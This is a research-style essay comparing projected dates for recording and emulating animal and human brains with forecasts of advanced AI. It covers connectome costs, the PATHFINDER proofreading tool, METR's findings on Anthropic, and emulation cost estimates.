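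Other researchers doubt that findings about the brain convert easily into algorithms. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a conversation published in 2022, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou says that converting them is often very difficult and the benefit marginal. He thinks neuroscience can mostly suggest which problems to tackle, and that AI researchers then need mathematics and engineering to solve them. Patel went further at the 2024 workshop, saying that engineers no longer need neuroscience experiments to build powerful AI, only more data and processing power. He wanted funders to be sceptical of experiments that promise to advance AI. But he thought AI could learn from the brain's ability to manage with few examples, and suggested pretraining vision systems on large models of how brains respond to many different stimuli. Such models resemble digital twins, which researchers can train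 on samples of neurons.

Ideas also increasingly move from AI to neuroscience. James DiCarlo told the same workshop that decades of anatomy had mapped the connections between visual areas in monkeys without explaining how they process images. Around 2013 his group instead set the unknown values in a model by training it to recognise objects. He said models built this way had become the best available hypotheses about the visual pathway that identifies objects. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, likewise argues that neuroscientists should check whether the principles behind generative AI also operate in brains. In this kind of work, researchers start with an algorithm and use recordings to test it, as they did with dopamine.

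Testing an algorithm can require much less data than discovering one. Feather and colleagues propose that a good model of the brain should behave like an animal, and that its internal activity should differ from an animal's no more than one animal's differs from another's. Two mice do not have matching sets of neurons, so researchers already compare them through samples and general patterns, and they could compare a model with a mouse in the same way.

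### Copying the learning algorithm

Byrnes makes the most direct case against waiting for full recordings. He argues that building brain-inspired AI is far easier than understanding the brain, because engineers need only the useful functions and can ignore most of the biology that carries them out. His example is a small cluster of neurons in crustaceans that drives the muscles of the stomach. After decades of work, researchers still find its mechanism extremely complicated, but it produces a rhythm that a programmer can generate with one line of code.

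The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about signal processors. He says an engineer replacing one has to reproduce only how it turns inputs into outputs, which involves a tiny fraction of its physical details. Cochlear implants work this way, and some 200,000 people were using them when he wrote. But their designers knew what an ear is for and could measure the sounds coming in. For much of the cortex, nobody knows which signals matter, and Hanson concedes that nobody knows how many there are.

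Byrnes also distinguishes the brain's learning algorithm from what it has learned. In a language model, the training procedure is short enough for a programmer to write down, but it can produce billions of weights or more. An adult's cortex likewise contains a lifetime of learned content. A recording of every neuron would mostly capture that content in use, with only indirect evidence of the procedure that created it. To study the procedure, researchers would need to watch connections change as an animal learns, and full capture as defined here does not require recording those changes.

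His argument depends heavily on the neocortex being fairly uniform. If every patch runs roughly the same algorithm, recording one patch thoroughly could reveal what the others do. But Aimone stresses that neural circuits vary considerably between brain regions. Even so, researchers could sample the regions one after another in different animals, as the International Brain Laboratory has done for 267 areas. Recording everywhere at once would be essential only if what AI lacks depended on how many regions interact from moment to moment, or if unrecorded neurons were causing the activity being studied.

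Byrnes is less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, older structures that control instincts and basic drives. He expects them to contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits, some with no tidy explanation, so understanding one would help little with the next. He also says his belief that researchers already vaguely understand the cortex is a gut feeling, and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He thinks they mean explaining every calculation and how neurons carry it out, which is a much bigger task than extracting an algorithm.

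Even strong supporters of NeuroAI do not claim that AI must wait for whole-brain recordings. In 2026 Zador and colleagues wrote that neuroscientists can already extract specific algorithms, thanks to the fruit fly connectome, Neuropixels probes, optogenetics and better tracking of behaviour. They may overstate what current tools can record, since they write that Neuropixels can record tens of thousands of neurons at once, while Zanichelli and colleagues report several thousand in their survey. But Zador and colleagues' research plan for the coming decade relies on principles that researchers can look for in partial recordings, such as learning at several speeds, with a fast memory system in the hippocampus and a slower one in the cortex.

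Near-complete data matter much more for emulation. To reproduce a particular brain, researchers need its learned content as well as its learning algorithm, and they have to know which biological details they can safely leave out. Byrnes expects that researchers trying to build an emulation will understand the brain's learning algorithms first, and that somebody will use those algorithms to build AI before the emulation is ready. If he is right, slow recording could delay emulation by decades without delaying brain-inspired AI as much.

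### Aimone's feedback loop

Aimone expects neural data and computing to speed each other up. In his account, smaller transistors lead to better sensors and analysis, which let neuroscientists collect more data. The data improve their understanding of the brain, which inspires new algorithms and new kinds of hardware, and these make it easier to collect and analyse data. He suggests this loop could replace Moore's law as the source of exponential progress in computing.

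He also sketched the order in which new algorithms might follow deep learning: first networks that handle time, then networks that combine incoming signals with expectations, then systems for memory and movement, and finally systems for higher thought and self-organisation. This order broadly follows the brain from the sensory areas at the back to the planning areas at the front. Progress since 2017 has not followed his list very closely. He expected recurrent networks, which feed outputs back as inputs, to become more powerful, but transformers, which process sequences without recurrence, became the basis of systems that write, program and answer questions.

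The weakest step in the loop is turning data into algorithms. Aimone himself says that the path from neuroscience to computing is not well established, and that much of deep learning rests on mid-twentieth-century neuroscience. If AI can use findings that old, collecting data faster may not speed up its progress much. He offers no measure of progress comparable to the number of transistors on a chip, though he considers using the amount of training data an algorithm needs.

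Computing has helped neuroscience much more than neuroscience has helped computing. Software now matches recorded spikes to individual neurons, outlines neurons in videos and traces them through electron microscope images. It has been especially useful for mapping the brain's wiring.

### Connectomes as a substitute for recordings

A connectome might supply much of what researchers cannot record, because they can map preserved tissue at their own pace. They can divide the slices among many microscopes, spend years imaging them and redo any images that come out badly. Scattered light is a minor problem in thin slices, and heat is not a problem because the tissue is already dead. The obstacles are money, data storage and the labour of checking the results.

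According to Zanichelli and colleagues, laboratories have completed several connectomes of adult fruit flies and imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish. Computers have traced the zebrafish neurons, but researchers were still correcting the results in 2025. Researchers have also mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, roughly 0.2% of the mouse brain's volume. Faster electron microscopes and AI-based tracing software helped reduce the cost per reconstructed neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

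The table multiplies the number of neurons by that cost and, separately, by a hypothetical cost of one dollar per neuron. The totals are probably too low for mammals, whose neurons are larger and more complicated in shape than a fish larva's.

| Brain | Neurons | At $100 per neuron | At $1 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | $140,000 |
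| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

A mouse connectome at today's cost per neuron would therefore be a very large scientific project, and a human one would be out of reach. The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2025, halving about every five years on average. At that pace, it would reach one dollar around 2060. It could happen sooner if most of the fall was recent, as the role of AI software suggests, but two estimates from different animals are not enough to tell.

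Proofreading is the main bottleneck. Software sometimes joins two neurons or breaks one into pieces, and people have to find and correct the errors. Expansion microscopy could reduce this work. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, spreading its parts far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to resolve synapses. They can also give each neuron a distinctive combination of proteins as a barcode, so that software can match separated fragments of the same cell. Storage would remain a problem, since images of even a small mammal's brain could take up an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

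### Inferring function from structure

A wiring map does not show what the neurons do. A simple model of a circuit needs an equation like this for each neuron:

τᵢ × d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ) + inputᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, τᵢ sets how quickly it responds, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*, and *f* turns a neuron's activity into its output. A connectome shows which connections exist, and the size of a synapse partly indicates its strength. Electron microscopy captures very little about the molecules that determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits, how quickly a cell responds, and how chemical signals alter both. Expansion microscopy can label some of these molecules, but most existing connectomes don't include them.

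Zanichelli and colleagues suggest using small animals to learn the missing rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Researchers would first record most of the neurons in a worm, fish larva or fly and test how they respond to stimulation, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal. They could look for the rules in these data and test them on neurons they had set aside. If the rules held up, researchers could apply them to a mammal's connectome and check the predictions against the sample of its activity they had recorded.

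Early models have produced encouraging but modest results. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models constrained by the worm's connectome reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits. Matching behaviour that researchers already understand is easier than predicting something new, and a model can do it even if many of its parameters are wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. They report that activity and wiring data from the same animal are exceptionally rare, and that even when such data exist, passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters.

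Rules from small animals may also fail in mammals. Most of the worm's neurons do not appear to spike, and a mouse's brain contains cell types that a fly's does not. The MICrONS data cover both activity and wiring in a mouse's visual cortex, so researchers could use them to test whether a rule learned in fish or flies works in at least one part of a mammal's brain. Extending the test to the cerebellum or brainstem would require samples from those regions, but not recordings of all their neurons at once.

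Byrnes thinks the order in which researchers learn about different parts of the brain matters more than how soon they can record all of it. He expects more wiring maps (connectomes) of the cortex to add only a little to what is known about its learning algorithm, because most of the detail reflects what the animal has learned. He considers maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem far more valuable, since researchers might learn from them how brains produce social instincts such as compassion. He hopes researchers will understand those instincts before they can copy the cortex's learning algorithm, so that they know how to give brain-like AI similar motives.

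## Recording dates set against forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027 to 2050 or later, so there might be between about a year and a few decades for a brain recording to influence the design of such AI. Most projected dates for recording or emulating a mammal's brain fall near the end of that period or after it, though advanced AI could bring them forward by speeding up neuroscience.

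### When forecasters expect advanced AI

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that updates its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, gives dates for an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought it as likely as not, was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. They had recently expected it in late 2029 and early 2032, respectively. They moved their dates earlier mainly because the length of programming task that AI can complete was doubling about every four months, faster than they had thought.

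Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that that measure has weaknesses, because nobody knows how long a task AI would have to manage to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. In August they added AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers as measures, and their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

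The dates moved much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. A company with this AI would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

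The main reason for the change was an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent research organisation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. An effect this large by November had less than a 4% chance in Kokotajlo's model.

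This evidence comes from one company over one year, and outsiders cannot fully check it. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to verify. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their conclusions.

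Other forecasts are later. In July 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, each from more than 1,800 forecasters. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts thought this was 80% likely to happen before 2100, and their median date if it does was 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

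The forecasts differ partly because they define advanced AI differently, which explains the four years between the two Metaculus dates. But the AI Futures Project and the expert panel also disagree about the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project expects AI much sooner, even though its definition, beating top experts at nearly everything, is at least as hard to meet as the panel's, beating the 90th-percentile professional. Some of this disagreement may have narrowed since, because the expert survey and the Metaculus figures both predate METR's findings.

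### When forecasters expect brain emulations

Forecasts for brains are scarcer, and most concern emulation, which needs more than a recording. Schons gives the most detailed ones in a 2026 essay. He estimates that a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a zebrafish larva's or a fruit fly's, could take three to eight years (roughly 2029 to 2034) and cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

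Schons calls the mouse and human estimates optimistic. He writes that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the work could take ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for humans, so the human date could be as late as the 2090s. He bases his dates on technological trends and conversations with researchers, and describes the estimate for small brains as partly guesswork. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals or people, so they would not reproduce any individual's memories or personality.

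Like the 2025 report he co-wrote, his plan relies on inferring much of the activity it does not record from structure and molecules, an approach he describes as speculative. His mouse date therefore does not imply a complete recording of a mouse brain by then. If that approach fails, a mouse emulation may have to wait for much larger recordings.

Slow progress on worms is a reason to be less optimistic about small brains. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* says that people have been trying to simulate the worm *C. elegans* for more than 25 years and are not much closer to simulating its whole brain, although they now have much better data and tools. Its author thinks the next attempt can succeed. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) also proposes starting with the worm, by observing and controlling its whole brain and mapping it down to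 its molecules.

Metaculus has several questions about the worm, most with few forecasters. Two of them assume that a project to measure how its neurons respond to input received funding by 2025. In Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025, will a tool*, 15 forecasters gave an 80% chance that someone could stimulate the worm's neurons and record all of them at once before 2031. In Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025, will a model* (2023), which closed to new forecasts at the end of 2023, 16 forecasters gave a 25% chance of a model that predicts what every neuron will do when one is stimulated. The forecasters evidently thought recording every neuron would be much easier than predicting what the neurons would do.

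Forecasts for emulating the worm use different standards of success. As of October 2025, 115 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020) gave a 33% chance that an emulation would satisfy top computational neuroscientists before 2030. A related question requires a model to reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy. The forecast was 2059 in one copy of the website and 2063 in another. That question had only ten forecasters, so one or two people changing their minds can move the date by years.

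In Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), 173 forecasters together gave a date of November 2073, with a range of 2042 to 2207. The 2073 date is about 25 years later than Schons's central estimate but within his margin of error.

### Comparing the dates

The table compares projected dates for recording and emulating brains with two of the AI forecasts, October 2032 from Metaculus and 2050 from the expert panel. The recording dates come from extending past growth, as calculated earlier, while the emulation dates are people's forecasts.

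| Brain milestone | Projected date | Before October 2032? | Before 2050? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulating a fish larva's or insect's brain (Schons) | 2029 to 2034 | Possibly | Yes |
| Imaging every neuron in a mouse, about twice per second | 2035 to 2048 | No | Yes |
| Emulating a mouse brain (Schons) | 2030s, or ten years later | Unlikely | Yes |
| Enough recording bandwidth for full capture in a mouse | 2058 or 2080 | No | No |
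| Recording every neuron in a mouse with electrodes | 2075 to 2127 | No | No |
| Emulating a human brain (Schons) | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | No | Possibly |
| Imaging every neuron in a person, about twice per second | 2051 to 2087 | No | No |
| Emulating a human brain (Metaculus) | November 2073 | No | Unlikely |
| Recording every neuron in a person with electrodes | 2112 to 2203 | No | No |

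All of these dates are in 2028 or later. If the AI Futures Project is right, the first AI to outperform top experts will have to use recordings that already exist or that researchers make within about a year.

The recording dates overlap with the Metaculus forecast for AI only for small animals. Researchers have already filmed most of a zebrafish larva's neurons slowly, and up to a third of them fast enough to detect most spikes. A full recording by 2032 would require combining that coverage and speed in one fish, which is roughly a threefold improvement. Recording a fish larva in 2031 would still leave AI developers little time to learn from it.

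Whole-brain recording in mice would come before advanced AI only if AI arrives late and the number of neurons imaged starts growing again. The record stayed at a million neurons from 2021 to 2025, and the dates in the table assume that it will resume rising. If imaging reached every neuron in 2045, researchers would have five years to use the data before the experts' median date for AI. But imaging is slow, so the recording would fall well short of full capture, which the bandwidth trend puts at 2058 or later.

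Even at the fastest fitted doubling time, electrodes would not record every neuron in a human brain before 2112, more than 60 years after the latest AI date in the table. The imaging date of 2051 has little practical meaning, because imaging every neuron would require genetically engineering a person's neurons and filming them through many centimetres of tissue.

Lifland and colleagues call for a deliberate slowdown in AI, which would give neuroscientists more time. It would have to delay advanced AI by at least 26 years, from 2032 to 2058, for them to be able to record a whole mouse brain in time.

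Comparing only the central dates leaves out their uncertainty. The Metaculus range for a human emulation begins in 2042, eight years before the experts' median date for AI, so emulation could come first. But in Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

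### Emulation after advanced AI

A memo posted online in 2026 likewise concludes that whole brain emulation is unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its author largely accepts Schons's dates and relies on the report Schons co-wrote, so the memo is not independent evidence about brains. The author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

The memo is more useful on what would happen next. Its author assumes that superintelligent AI could automate nearly all the computing and planning, then works out how long the physical steps would take:

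1. Researchers have to learn how each type of neuron responds to input and how it changes over hours and days. One way is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature before each round of experiments.
2. Researchers then have to scan at least one mouse brain and check that an emulation built from the scan behaves correctly. A human scan destroys the brain, so they cannot go back for a molecule they forgot to label.
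3. Finally, they have to preserve, slice, swell, stain and photograph a human brain. The chemistry alone takes several weeks. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue.

The steps mostly have to happen in that order. The author's most optimistic total is about six months, if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion. Over a year is more realistic. None of the steps involves recording every neuron in a living human brain, so this estimate does not show that AI could make that possible in a year.

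Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In December 2024, 49 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* put the chance at 1.5%, with a range of 0.1% to 30%. The memo's estimate is for the minimum time a well-funded project would need with superintelligent help, while the Metaculus forecasters also had to consider whether anyone would pay for such a project and how capable AI would be five years after AGI.

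Cost might remove much of the incentive to emulate human brains. The memo's central estimate is that running one human emulation in real time would require about 20,000 of the graphics processors used for AI and cost $40,000 an hour. The same processors could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. An emulation would therefore make economic sense only for work that needed a human mind.

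### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Some people worry that money for brain emulation would bring advanced AI closer. The memo's author estimates that an investment of $100 million would do so by about a day, using this formula:

gain in AI progress = neuroscience's share of AI progress × the investment's share of relevant neuroscience spending

The central values are 3% and 7%, which multiply to 0.21%. If all the money were spent in one year, AI would progress 0.21% faster that year and gain about 0.8 days. Spreading the money over ten years would produce a tenth of that gain each year, so the total would be the same.

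The 3% comes partly from a list of 20 important ideas in AI. The author judged that neuroscience directly caused two of them, the neural network and the convolutional network. Five had a weak connection, and thirteen had none. The author inferred that neuroscience had contributed about 20% of progress over AI's whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing in the past five. Relevant neuroscience also receives at most about 2% as much money as AI research. The author settled on an average of 3%, while considering zero the most likely value.

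These inputs are uncertain. The list counts the neural network as one of 20 ideas, although most of the others depend on it. The 7% is based on world spending of $1 billion to $2 billion a year on relevant neuroscience, but other passages of the memo give $2 billion to $4 billion, and about $500 million for all basic neuroscience. With those figures, the result would be anywhere from 0.3 to 2 days. The memo's own range is 0.2 to 4 days. An AI model wrote most of the appendix that contains the calculation.

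The bigger weakness is the assumption that progress is proportional to spending. The author also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience reveals something fundamental and advances AI by five years. That averages one year per decade, or a 10% contribution, for which the formula gives about 2.6 days. But the investment would almost certainly change nothing, with a small chance of saving years, so the average does not describe a likely outcome.

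*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any research programme that made serious progress towards emulation would probably also advance AI, because extracting some of the brain's abilities is much easier than copying the whole brain. It concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be harmful. This is compatible with the estimate of one day if $100 million is unlikely to buy serious progress. The disagreement matters more for a programme costing tens of billions, like the one Schons thinks a human emulation would need.

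### How much AI could speed up neuroscience

The best evidence that AI can accelerate neuroscience comes from tracing neurons in images of dead tissue. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the human labor needed to correct tracing software's mistakes in a complete mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. According to Schons, Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that reduces this work about 80-fold. PATHFINDER uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked. The network is used to check whether joining two fragments would produce the shape of a real neuron, and PATHFINDER rejects the join if it would not.

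An 80-fold reduction would cut the Wellcome Trust's cost estimate to between $90 million and $260 million. Nobody has yet shown that the saving holds across a whole mouse brain. At the speed Schons gives, 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, checking 420 cubic millimetres would still take more than six million hours, so it would have to be done in parallel on a huge scale. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years, compared with up to 17 in the Wellcome Trust's estimate. He attributes the shorter time partly to PATHFINDER and partly to expansion microscopy and protein barcodes, which are advances in chemistry and biology.

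Better software could also get more out of recordings from living brains. If AI could distinguish ten neurons per electrode instead of the usual three, recording a whole mouse brain would take less than a third as many electrodes. This is conjecture, and the limited information in each electrode's signal restricts how many neurons software can distinguish. AI might also help engineers design thinner probes or indicators that need less light, but someone would still have to make them and test them in animals.

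AI cannot change how quickly a spike's voltage fades with distance, how strongly tissue scatters light or how much heat a brain tolerates. It also cannot make an animal grow up or learn a task much faster. Recording single neurons in people requires surgery, which patients or volunteers must agree to. A robot might insert probes more quickly, but researchers would still have to wait months to see whether scar tissue forms around the probes.

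The zebrafish dataset ZAPBench shows how much time the physical work can take. Schons reports that teams from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google began working together in 2019 to record a larva's brain activity and then map the wiring of the same brain. They needed hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million to get both the recording and a scan from one fish. AI can speed up the most laborious part, correcting the wiring map, but it would have helped much less with the failed attempts unless it could have predicted them.

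Steps that AI cannot accelerate limit the overall gain. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a ten-year project spends four years on analysis and six on surgery, chemistry and waiting for animals. Making the analysis 80 times faster shortens the project to just over six years, a speed-up of about 1.7. Even instant analysis would save only four years. Schons similarly doubts that AI will shorten his timelines dramatically, because emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which need skills that people take years to learn in the laboratory.

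AI research may show the same effect. The Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the company's overall progress had only about doubled. The comparison is loose, because the employees estimated their own productivity and the doubling covers a year. Still, AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so the gap could well be larger in work with living animals.

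Speeding up neuroscience more than this would probably require replacing experiments with simulations. The memo's author suggests simulating the molecules in a synapse to learn how it changes, instead of growing neurons and measuring them. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Superintelligent AI might find algorithms that greatly reduce this cost, but it could do little to shorten the months that living neurons take to mature. Nobody has shown that the simulations would be accurate enough, and researchers would need recordings from living brains to check.
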